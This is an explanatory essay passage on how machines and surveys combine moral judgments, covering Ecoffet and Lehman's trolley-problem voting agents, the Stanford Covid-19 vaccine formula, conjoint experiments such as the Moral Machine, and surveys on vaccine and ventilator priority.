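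The argument also assumes that if some doses are worth moving, all of them are. The first celebrity's endorsement probably does more good than the fiftieth's. Suppose the first endorsement averts 0.00075 deaths and each further one averts half as many as the one before, so that twenty together avert the 0.0015 deaths of the small-benefit case. Taking a dose from a person over 75 causes 0.0004 expected deaths, so a utilitarian would move only one. If the doses come from health workers or people aged 50 to 75, each causes 0.00004 expected deaths, and a utilitarian would move five.

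A utilitarian with these beliefs would delay fewer people when each had more to lose. The researchers found the same general pattern in their participants and took it as evidence against utilitarianism, but it can't be, because utilitarianism predicts that pattern.

The answers don't show that participants were utilitarians, either. Given these numbers, a utilitarian would treat health workers and people aged 50 to 75 alike, but participants treated those two groups most differently. They may have imagined other risks, or cared about something besides deaths. The researchers' view of the utilitarian answer would be right if the campaign needed all 100 doses and had a large effect. In that case, delaying vaccination for 100 people over 75 would cause 0.04 expected deaths and avert 0.15. The scenario would have to include these conditions before anyone could classify the answers.

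### Combining moral theories in a machine

So far every gain and loss has been in the same unit, but this doesn't work when a machine has to combine moral theories. A utilitarian counts harms, a deontologist counts broken rules, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021; first released in 2020) studies this problem with simulated trolley cases.

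Ecoffet and Lehman's agent moves around a gridworld, a small board of squares. A trolley advances one square at a time towards a group of people that varies in size. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead. The agent uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and it has a separate reward for each theory. The utilitarian score is −1 for every person harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, so it is −1 for turning the trolley and 0 for doing nothing.

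Each theory also has a credence, which is how strongly the agent or its designer believes it, and the credences add up to 1. The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each option's scores by the matching credences, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. With equal credences and five people on the track, turning the trolley scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1. Doing nothing scores 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5, so the agent turns the trolley.

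The designer could just as well have scored the deontological violation as −10. The theory would still rank doing nothing above turning the trolley, but turning it would now score −5.5, and the agent would let five people die because of a choice of units.

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its units, so they treated the theories as voters. In their Nash voting method, a separate program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent weights each program's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. When there is only one trolley problem, saving votes has no benefit, so each program uses its whole budget and the theory with the higher credence wins regardless of how many people are on the track. If deontology had a credence of 51%, for example, the agent would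 do nothing whether the trolley was heading for two people or 2,000.

The number of people began to matter when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know how many people the second would involve. The programs then learned to save votes in case the second decision had more at stake.

Nash voting also ruled out compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, turn the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores were −1 for pushing, −2 for turning and minus the number of people on the track for doing nothing. The deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. Turning the trolley is a plausible middle course, since it saves most of the people and avoids the worst violation. Apart from minor glitches in training, the agent never turned the trolley, because that option did not have the highest score under either theory.

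The alternative, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by how widely they usually vary across the situations the agent meets, and it does not let the programs vote tactically. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that the track holds two people half of the time and ten people the other half. The utilitarian scores for the two actions differ by 1 when there are two people and by 9 when there are ten, while the deontological scores always differ by 1. The standard deviation is about 3.2 for the utilitarian scores and 0.5 for the deontological ones. After the division, the utilitarian case for turning the trolley has a strength of 0.3 with two people and 2.8 with ten, and the deontological case for doing nothing always has a strength of 2. At equal credences, the agent therefore turns the trolley only when there are ten people. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments,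 variance voting responded to the number of people and chose the compromise when the credences were close.

The method also let an option that neither theory would ever choose change the agent's decision. The researchers added a "doomsday" action that would harm a vast number of people, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. The agent then did nothing in many cases where it had previously turned the trolley. The doomsday action widens the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological scores, so dividing by the spread makes the other utilitarian differences tiny. In the simplified example, the strength of the case for saving ten people drops from 2.8 to 0.06, while the case for doing nothing drops only from 2 to 0.2.

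A designer could delete an option as obviously bad as doomsday, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no general way to remove the problem. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow suggests there may not be one. It shows that a voting system that doesn't use chance can't always both follow unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter decides every outcome. Variance voting always follows unanimous preferences, so irrelevant options must sometimes change its result. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting has the opposite weakness, but offer no proof.

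These experiments give reason for caution about inferring a machine's moral character from its answer. Two agents with the same moral theories and credences can make different choices in the same trolley scenario because their designers chose different voting rules, or because one agent had an extra option that it would never choose.

### Later ways of combining theories

Some later researchers have stopped using weights. Kolker and colleagues let the designer rank the theories, with ties allowed, without specifying how much more important one is than another. Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In their model, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits two hours for his next delivery. If he takes Carla's insulin, each of them has a 25% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths falls from 0.84 to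 0.5, but Carla, who had nothing to do with the accident, now bears half of the remaining risk.

Their program evaluates each action in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes, checking whether the outcome violates a moral theory and whether another action would have made that violation less likely. It then chooses the action with the lowest probability of justified regret. This avoids expressing the harm of a theft as a fraction of a death. But in any strict ranking, a small concern at the top can override a huge one lower down.

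Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, keep the weights but adjust them to the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. The insulin could save many more people, but only if the blockade continues, which the robot can't forecast reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the weight of utilitarianism when the robot evaluates the insulin room. The more cautious of their two methods lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2.

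In their example the patient's room wins by 1.2 to 0.2. It would also have won without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, because they scored the deontological duty to the patient at 3 and the utilitarian benefit of the insulin at 1. If both scores were 1, the insulin room would win by 0.6 to 0.4 without the adjustment and lose by 0.4 to 0.2 with it.

Szabo and Modgil also prove that such adjustments can lead an agent to choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In their illustration, the insulin room scores 1 and the patient's room 0 under one theory, and they score 4 and 3 under another. Both theories favour the insulin, but the adjusted totals favour the patient by 2.61 to 2.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data, and argue that it need not be a fault. The illustration is less persuasive than the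 proof because it depends on the arbitrary starting point of a theory's scale. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores leaves its preference just as strong, but the insulin room then wins by 1 to 0.

Researchers have also used voting to combine people's views. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed learning a model of each person's preferences, predicting how everyone would rank the options in a new dilemma, and applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that ethical principles could be the voters instead, perhaps after people have chosen the principles. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), many AI systems give the people they affect no way to provide such input. As a recent alternative, the prompt in *MET* (2026)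 asks a language model to select its own criteria from a menu that includes maximising expected value, avoiding the most harmful outcome and following the most probable moral theory.

### Asking about goals instead of cases

Most surveys about scarce organs ask which patients should come first. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) think this confuses means with ends. When American officials developed a new scoring system for lungs, for instance, they asked people to compare attributes such as blood type and distance from the donor. A respondent may have firm views about saving lives and treating patients fairly without knowing how much weight distance should get to serve those aims.

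For heart transplants, the researchers instead asked people to compare the long-run results of whole policies. Under the first policy in one pair, each donor heart added 9.7 years of life, 53.5% of untransplanted patients survived a year on the waiting list, and 62.6% of patients from disadvantaged communities received transplants. The second policy raised the gain to 10.4 years and survival to 67.4%, but lowered the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities to 57.2%. The policy descriptions also included the transplant rates overall and for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance that hearts travelled.

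Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, each making about 40 comparisons. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to the six goals and took the average. Years of life gained received the most weight, followed by survival on the waiting list. The researchers then used an optimisation program to find which past allocations would have served these goals best, and trained a neural network to imitate them without information about the future.

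In a simulation of April to December 2019, the resulting policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, while the existing American policy achieved 66%. The scores use the 26 respondents' own weights, so they measure how well each policy served those people's goals, not how good it is by other standards. A much simpler policy, which gave each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life, reached 92%. Most of the improvement would therefore have been possible without the survey, although the optimised policy did more for disadvantaged patients.

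Averaging is also an aggregation rule, and it can hide disagreement. Hard-to-match patients received an average weight of 0.10, but the standard deviation was 0.16, so a few respondents must have cared about them far more than the rest. The researchers acknowledge other ways of combining the answers.

Questions about goals are useful for a policy that affects thousands of patients, because respondents can see effects that no single case reveals, but they are much less useful for finding out whether people object to the means. For example, the switch and footbridge cases have the same outcomes, so a survey about outcomes could not distinguish them. Similarly, an allocation policy might achieve good average results by treating some patients in a way that respondents would reject if they saw the individual decision. A careful designer would ask about goals, use the program to generate a policy,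 and then show people some of the resulting decisions.

Experts can set good goals and still write rules that don't serve them. The committee that guided Covid-19 vaccination in the United States wanted to maximise benefits, promote justice and reduce health inequities. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) argues that the committee's recommendations contradicted these principles, for example by giving priority to too broad a range of health care workers and by using an age of at least 75 as the only sign of a high risk of death.

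### The Stanford vaccine algorithm

A similar failure at Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, helped to motivate the vaccination experiment. Michigan Public (2020) reported that in December 2020, only seven of more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were selected for the first 5,000 doses, though many residents were treating Covid-19 patients. Some senior doctors who had worked from home since March were selected. Ramanayake and colleagues cite the case as one in which an algorithm ignored stakeholder utilities, though they mistakenly place it at Harvard.

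Stanford's managers blamed the algorithm, which was a formula written by people rather than learned from data. It gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and a higher score meant an earlier dose. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), the formula included how common Covid-19 was in each job and department, as well as the share of the hospital's tests that came from each job. These were meant to stand in for exposure to Covid-19 patients, but they were poor measures of it. A count of tests, for instance, partly reflects who has access to testing. Ramanayake and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that the formula did not consider exposure.

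Employees also got points for being over 65 or under 25, so most residents got none for age. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, suggest that the formula was designed mainly to prevent deaths rather than infections. They describe a 68-year-old clinician who normally treats patients in the hospital but now sees them by video. This clinician's age and job title would put them near the front of the queue, despite almost no contact with the virus at work.

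Preventing deaths was a defensible aim, and it doesn't require ignoring exposure. The risk of dying from an infection caught at work is the chance of catching it multiplied by the chance of dying from it. In an invented example, the clinician at home has a 0.01% chance of a work-related infection and a 2% chance of dying if infected, which gives a risk of death of 2 in a million. A resident with a 2% chance of infection and a 0.05% chance of dying if infected has a risk of 10 in a million. A formula that adds points for age to points for exposure, as Stanford's seems to have done, can still rank the clinician first because the points for age count even when exposure is close to zero.

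Stanford's leaders also considered risks outside the hospital. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) quotes a department chair who said that the formula favoured people "at greatest risk of transmission from outside the hospital". This fits poorly with the California Department of Public Health's *Allocation Guidelines COVID 19 Vaccine Phase 1A*, which based priority on exposure during work, not outside it. There is a case for protecting staff who live in badly affected neighbourhoods, many of whom are cleaners or porters, but Stanford should have decided this openly rather than leaving it as a side effect of the points.

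The same department chair told the newspaper that most residents would have been included in the first 10,000 doses. The leaders had not realised what would happen with only 5,000. A ranking can look reasonable and still exclude nearly everyone in a group at a particular cutoff, which is hard to see from the formula. A trial run would have revealed the problem. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist whom Ross and Brodwin interviewed, suggested asking employees to enter their age, job and level of training before the hospital used the tool, then checking who ranked highest.

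Other hospitals represented exposure more directly. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that the University of California's medical centre in San Francisco put everyone who worked in its Covid-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in the same priority group. Just over half of its first 896 vaccinated employees were nurses and residents. *Factors Associated With COVID-19 Vaccine Receipt by Health Care Personnel* describes a hospital that ranked staff by their contact with patients, including how long they spent on direct care and how likely they were to breathe in airborne particles. After the protests, Stanford dropped its formula and asked department heads for lists of the people at highest risk. Its new plan still considered age and health, but also sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with emergency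 rooms, intensive care and Covid-19 units at the top.

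## Measuring trade-offs and choosing the answer options

In the worked examples so far, a designer decided how much each gain and loss should count. Researchers can instead estimate the weights people use by showing them pairs of candidates and recording whom they choose. The estimates depend on which answers the survey offers. People who must choose between saving a man and saving a woman will name one of them, even if they would rather toss a coin.

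### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees short descriptions, called profiles, of two people or options. A profile lists several attributes, such as age and occupation, and a computer sets each attribute at random. The respondent chooses one profile and then usually sees another pair. Because the computer sets the attributes independently, older people in the profiles are no more likely than younger ones to be nurses, and the researcher can separate the effect of age from that of occupation. Ramanayake and colleagues couldn't separate these effects in their vaccination experiment, because their three groups differed in occupation, age and risk.

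Suppose a survey asks which of two candidates should get a dose of vaccine. Each candidate is 30 or 70 years old and works as a nurse or an office clerk. Each of the four kinds of candidate appears equally often, against a randomly drawn rival. The table shows how often respondents chose each kind, using invented numbers.

| | Aged 70 | Aged 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
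| Office clerk | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Average | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15 points |

Researchers usually summarise such data with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes. For age, the formula is:

AMCE = Σ P(c) × [Y(70, c) − Y(30, c)]

Here c is a combination of the candidate's other attributes, in this example just the occupation. P(c) is how often that combination occurs, and Y is the share of such profiles that respondents choose. The result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 percentage points. The same calculation for occupation gives 40 points, so being a nurse helped a candidate much more than being old. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a researcher can also get the AMCE by subtracting one average from the other, as in the bottom row of the table.

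The effect of age depends on the mix of candidates. If nine candidates in ten were clerks, the weights would be 0.1 and 0.9 and the effect would be 19 points, even if every percentage in the upper rows stayed the same.

### Why the AMCE is not a share of people

A positive AMCE does not necessarily mean that most people prefer the attribute, as an invented example shows. Of 100 respondents, 60 always choose a nurse over a clerk, and they favour the older candidate only when the occupations match. The other 40 always choose the younger candidate, and they favour nurses only when the ages match. If two profiles are identical, everyone picks at random.

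| Respondents | Share of 30-year-olds chosen | Share of 70-year-olds chosen | Effect of being 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who put occupation first | 37.5% | 62.5% | −25 points |
| 40 who put age first | 75% | 25% | +50 points |
| All 100 | 52.5% | 47.5% | +5 points |

When everything else is equal, 60% of these people prefer the 70-year-old, but the AMCE favours the 30-year-old. The minority has more influence on the average because age decides more of its choices. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that such reversals can occur even when every respondent is rational.

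The 5 points still correctly measure how much being 30 improves a candidate's chances. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, distinguishes estimating what gets a profile selected from describing what people prefer, and argues that researchers have largely overlooked the difference.

An AMCE near zero is just as easy to misread, because opposite preferences can cancel out. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) gives the example of an American immigration survey in which the applicant's country of origin seemed to matter little overall but may have mattered to respondents with strongly ethnocentric views.

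### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website is a very large conjoint experiment. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, the brakes of a driverless car fail, and the car must either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group has one to five members. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

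The experiment covered nine factors. Six described who was in the groups: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, male or female, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. Each session had 13 accidents, with two focused on each of these six factors and one completely random. The other three factors, which varied across all the accidents, were whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

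Visitors most strongly favoured sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE was 0.49, or 49 percentage points, for sparing the young, but only 0.06 for letting the car stay on course.

The 0.49 is the difference between the younger and older groups' chances of being spared, not the share of people who favour the young. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that the scenarios about age always set a younger group against an older one, so the two chances add up to 100%. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these decisions and the older group in about 25.5%. Because these are shares of decisions, they could arise if nearly everyone leans towards the young, or if a large majority always spares the young and a minority always spares the old.

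The size of the effect also depends on the experiment's design. In most conjoint experiments, a young candidate sometimes faces another young one, so age can't influence that choice. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such matched pairs equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species. The age effect would then fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, even though nobody's views had changed. The 0.49 is therefore not directly comparable with age effects from other surveys.

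The researchers acknowledge that their self-selected sample may not match any country's population. They defend the data by pointing out that differences between countries' answers followed known cultural and economic differences. For example, visitors from countries with greater economic inequality also treated high- and low-status characters more unequally. This makes random clicking unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that the averages represent the public, because internet users interested in driverless cars could be overrepresented in every country.

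Awad and colleagues also sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into clusters with similar answers:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere, as was its preference for people of high status.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It favoured the young and people of high status more strongly, and also showed strong preferences for women and the fit. Its preference for humans over pets was weaker.

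The clusters mostly differ in how much weight visitors gave to each factor. Even a small weight is ambiguous, however, because the website could not distinguish a visitor who slightly favoured women when forced to choose from one who believed that a car should be designed to favour them. Both would click on the same picture.

### Adding an option for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the question itself had produced the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. They randomly assigned 2,352 people, from roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain, to one of two versions of a survey. Each question concerned a single feature, such as gender. In the forced version, participants decided, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other version added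 a third option to treat the lives of both groups equally.

When participants had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. These figures are compatible because a person can slightly prefer saving women and still object strongly to a car that acts on that preference, and the forced choice measures only the preference.

The forced version also closely reproduced the Moral Machine's worldwide pattern, even though Bigman and Gray's samples were much closer to the general population than the website's users were. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the website's results, at least in these two countries.

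In the first study, the equal treatment option did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study, in which 843 Americans could choose a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Law-breaking was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law. This may be because people choose whether to cross illegally but don't choose their age or sex.

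In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people it could save and whether it had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. This comparison can't show what people think about each personal feature, because somebody who wanted to spare children but not the rich had to accept or reject all the personal features together.

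In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues concede that visitors to the Moral Machine could not state a preference for equality. They argue that visitors could still have ignored age and chosen on some other basis, and that the age effect would have disappeared if millions had done so. This is possible, but a visitor who wants cars to ignore age would also have to suppress any sympathy for the child on the screen.

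Awad and colleagues' objection to the wording is stronger. Bigman and Gray's first study specified who would be killed in the two unequal options but described the equal option in terms that had only positive connotations. Awad and colleagues suggest that an equally accurate description would be a car that "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that support for equality was at least 16 percentage points lower in the second study for half of the questions, and they attribute this to the less flattering wording. Wording probably explains some of the drop, but the second study also used a different kind of sample.

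The reply also presents new data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to state their preferences after making their 13 decisions. Visitors could move the age slider, for example, towards a baby or an elderly person, or leave it in the middle to value them equally. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course. It was also the most common for social status, although the same visitors' decisions had favoured people of high status. On other sliders, visitors clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally.

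Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, calculated from the accidents they had just judged. This may have drawn people towards their earlier answers. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted, for each slider, only the people who had moved it. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because a starting point can also influence how far people move the slider.

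Both sides' evidence indicates that most people don't want cars to act on gender, fitness or status, so the Moral Machine's effects are not good evidence of public support for such a rule. The question of age remains unsettled. About 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, while the slider users favoured the young. The reply shows that wording affects the level of support for equality, but not that wording produced most of the 80%. A researcher could test this by randomly varying both the wording and the type of answer within one representative sample.

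Even a clear majority for equal treatment would not settle what the car should do, because a car that ignores age could save the larger group, stay in its lane or choose at random. People who want it to ignore age may disagree about which of these it should do.

### Who should get a vaccine or a ventilator

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used conjoint experiments to study allocation dilemmas. *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands* (Reeskens, Roosma and Wanders, 2021) surveyed 1,461 members of a representative Dutch panel in October 2020. Each respondent chose between two patients for an intensive care bed and between two people for an early vaccine. The profiles varied in age, weight and occupation, and in whether the person had gone on holiday to Barcelona against official travel advice. The intensive care question stated that both patients had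 the same chance of survival.

Taking the holiday had the largest effect, lowering a person's chance of selection by 31.5 percentage points for intensive care and 28.5 for the vaccine. Unemployed people were 23.4 and 22.3 points less likely to be selected than nurses, respectively, and obesity lowered the chance of selection by 7.4 and about 5 points.

On average, Dutch respondents gave 77-year-olds and 27-year-olds about equal priority for the vaccine, but this average hid a disagreement between age groups. Respondents aged 16 to 40 favoured the 77-year-old by 20.7 points, while those over 60 favoured the 27-year-old by 7.5. According to a later review by Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries*, Knotz and colleagues found a similar pattern in Switzerland, where younger and older people gave priority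 to each other.

Reeskens and colleagues used a forced choice to keep egalitarian values from influencing the answers. This is a sensible way to find out which attributes decide between two people with equal medical claims. But the researchers also conclude that the Dutch favour penalising people who ignored the rules, which a forced choice can't establish. As the question about men and women shows, people may use an attribute when they have to choose and still reject it as a basis for policy. At the end of the survey, 49 respondents raised concerns about the task, and one wrote that they would rather not choose at all.

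Munzert and colleagues surveyed 4,366 people in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States between September and December 2020. In the conjoint part, each respondent saw four pairs of people and chose who in each pair should get the vaccine first. Nurses and physicians were about 30 percentage points more likely to be chosen than unemployed people. Having a medical condition raised the chance of being chosen by about 15 points. In most of the countries, people aged 61 or 76 were about 10 points more likely to be chosen than 27-year-olds, but German respondents favoured the middle age groups.

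Respondents also gave some priority to parents, citizens and people who had registered early, although none of the five countries' initial vaccination plans used these criteria. Right-leaning respondents favoured citizens over non-citizens by about 10 points and left-leaning respondents by about 3. Otherwise, the researchers found little difference between groups of respondents.

Age had a different effect in an intensive care scenario. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to imagine serving on an ethics committee with one ventilator and two patients who would almost certainly die without it. Each participant judged ten pairs of patients and had to choose one patient in each of the first five. A patient's chance of getting the ventilator was 29.9 percentage points higher with an 80% chance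 of survival than with a 20% chance, and 28.3 points lower at age 75 than at age 25.

Features that reflected a patient's contribution to others had smaller effects. Having children added 9.4 points, being vaccinated 7.7 and doing volunteer work 3.8. Being overweight subtracted 3 points, and the effect of a disability was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants gave no advantage to a patient who was already on the ventilator, even though experts have debated at length whether doctors may take a ventilator away from one patient to save another.

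The table compares the oldest and youngest candidates in these experiments.

| Resource and place | Effect of being in the oldest group rather than the youngest |
|---|---|
| Intensive care bed, Netherlands | −13.6 points |
| Ventilator, North America and Europe | −28.3 points |
| Vaccine, Netherlands | No significant difference |
| Vaccine, five countries | About +10 points, except in Germany |

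The results for vaccines and intensive care need not conflict. Covid-19 is more dangerous for older people, so they have more to gain from a vaccine. But saving a 25-year-old with a ventilator will usually add more years of life than saving an older patient. People who want to do the most good could therefore favour the old for vaccines and the young for ventilators. Respondents in both vaccine surveys also cared about usefulness, strongly favouring nurses over the unemployed. The sizes of these preferences are harder to compare because each survey described candidates with a different set of attributes.

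### One public, several pictures

Before giving respondents the paired choices, Munzert and colleagues asked them to rank eight groups by vaccine priority. Health workers came first, with an average rank of 2.3. People with medical conditions and the elderly completed the top three everywhere except in Germany. Leading politicians, professional athletes and business leaders came near the bottom, at around sixth on average. The ranking task gave respondents no reason to think that vaccinating an athlete would persuade anyone else to get vaccinated, so it may not predict whether they would refuse to give early doses to celebrities.

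After the paired choices, the researchers asked people to name the most important characteristic in their own words. About 40% mentioned old age, although age had only a modest influence on their choices. The researchers suggest that people may not always know which rules of thumb they follow. The formats may also have measured different things. The open question shows which group comes to mind, and somebody who writes "the elderly" may be thinking of frail people at high risk. The profiles in the conjoint experiment listed medical conditions separately, so the choices show how much age matters when the respondent already knows about the person's health.

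In the last five pairs of Keßler and Krumpal's experiment, participants could let a lottery decide which patient got the ventilator. They did so in only 20.3% of the pairs, but 61.6% of participants used the lottery at least once. Those who used it therefore did so in about 1.6 of their five pairs on average. Most of them apparently saw it as a solution for particular pairs and not as a general rule.

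The same participants also rated eight procedures from 1 ("not fair at all") to 6 ("very fair"). Giving priority to the patients most likely to survive scored highest, at 5.0, and random selection scored lowest, at 2.4. Keßler and Krumpal conclude that the public clearly rejects lotteries, but they had described random selection as a procedure that ignores individual characteristics. A participant could reject such a procedure and still want to draw lots between two patients with similar prospects, which is how medical ethicists usually recommend using lotteries.

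Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, asked about lotteries without mentioning an alternative. Their 15,380 respondents in 14 countries read about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Half judged a plan to draw names from a container, and the other half judged a plan to have a committee of independent physicians select the nurses who would benefit most. Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 37.25 for the lottery and 61.19 for the committee. Agreement with the lottery ranged from 21.1 in Chile to 62.33 in India. The committee scored higher in every country, but in China, India and Uganda the difference was not statistically reliable.

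The score of 37.25 is an average rating, not the percentage of people who accepted the lottery. In most of the countries, the most common answer was close to 0, but others agreed strongly enough to raise the average. The wording also favoured the committee. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that physicians could tell exactly which nurses would benefit most, which would be very difficult with 1,000 nurses.

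People may avoid a lottery even when they see no difference between the candidates. Thomas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Dutch students had one hospital bed for two patients. Most students said that the patients were equally deserving, and 36% considered a coin flip fair, but only 17% chose to use one, and the others picked a patient. So a researcher can't assume that a respondent who passes over the lottery saw a moral reason to prefer one patient.

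These results need not contradict Bigman and Gray's finding that nearly everyone wants equal treatment. A car that ignores gender ignores something most people consider irrelevant, while a lottery for ventilators may ignore who is likely to survive. If a researcher labels both "equality", the public will look inconsistent when it may think that some differences matter and others don't.

### Choosing a format

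A forced choice is most useful for finding out what makes people choose one candidate over another. Because respondents must answer every pair, including difficult ones they would otherwise skip, researchers can detect small influences, such as the penalty for obesity in the Dutch survey. However, researchers can't tell from the totals which respondents would have refused to choose, were indifferent or wanted the candidates treated equally. Similarly, people in the vaccination experiment who rejected the whole plan still had to enter a number from 1 to 100.

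Forced choices are also a poor guide to situations in which people can refuse to choose. Miller and Ziegler (2024) argue in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments* that allowing respondents to abstain can change both the size and the direction of an AMCE. Suppose 90 of 100 people have no strong view about whether a man or a woman should get a dose, but lean towards the woman if they must choose. The other 10 firmly favour the man. A forced choice gives the woman 90% of the votes. If the 90 are allowed to abstain and do, the man gets all the remaining votes.

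Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The forced result predicts what would happen if all 100 people had to decide, while the result with abstention shows who cares enough to insist on an option. A company that wants public support for a rule needs to know both results, as well as the fact that 90% of people didn't want to choose.

If a study adds the option "treat them equally", people may choose it because they believe in equality, because they can't decide or because it spares them an unpleasant thought. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher can offer separate answers, such as drawing lots, having no preference and declining to decide. Each answer should also describe what happens next, because "draw lots, so that one of the two patients dies by chance" is harder to choose just to avoid an unpleasant thought than "treat both patients equally".

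Ratings let respondents judge each candidate separately, so they can accept both or reject both. *Changing the lens* (Treger, 2025) finds that the results of a conjoint experiment can depend on whether people choose or rate, and notes that many researchers still report only choices. A simple precaution is to collect both. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) describes a survey that added a five-point acceptability rating to check whether the findings depended on the forced choice.

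Rankings suit policies that put people in a queue, as a vaccination schedule does. Ranking broad groups can't separate the effect of age from that of health, but ranking several randomly generated profiles can. Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) prove that these rankings can yield the same AMCE as ordinary paired choices, and more efficiently, because each task produces more comparisons. The proof assumes that people's preferences are consistent, so that adding a third profile does not change how they order the first two.

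It is best to ask about the rule directly, as well as about individual cases, when studying what rule a machine should follow. A respondent judging a single case sees one child and one old man, while a respondent judging a policy considers a car that will apply the same rule to every child and every old man. The status sliders in the Moral Machine show that the same people can answer the two kinds of question differently.

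Researchers who compare answer formats should assign them to participants at random. Bigman and Gray did this in their first study, so they could attribute the change in answers to the extra option. Keßler and Krumpal always offered the lottery after five forced choices. Some participants may have used it because they were tired of choosing, and others may have ignored it because they had already settled on a way to decide.

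An experiment could easily test how the answer options affect choices in the vaccination dilemma. Participants would be randomly split into two groups. The first could keep the official schedule or give some doses to celebrities. The second could also draw lots for those doses or decline to decide. If 60% of the first group but only 25% of the second gave doses to celebrities, while support for the schedule barely changed, much of the first group's apparent willingness to break the rule would have come from people who preferred an option they weren't given.

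## Interpreting people's answers: moral theory and real behaviour

Even a survey with well-chosen answer options records only what people chose, but researchers usually want to know more. If a respondent says they would push the man off the footbridge, researchers may infer that the respondent reasons like a utilitarian. They may also infer that the respondent would do so in real life.

### The dual-process account

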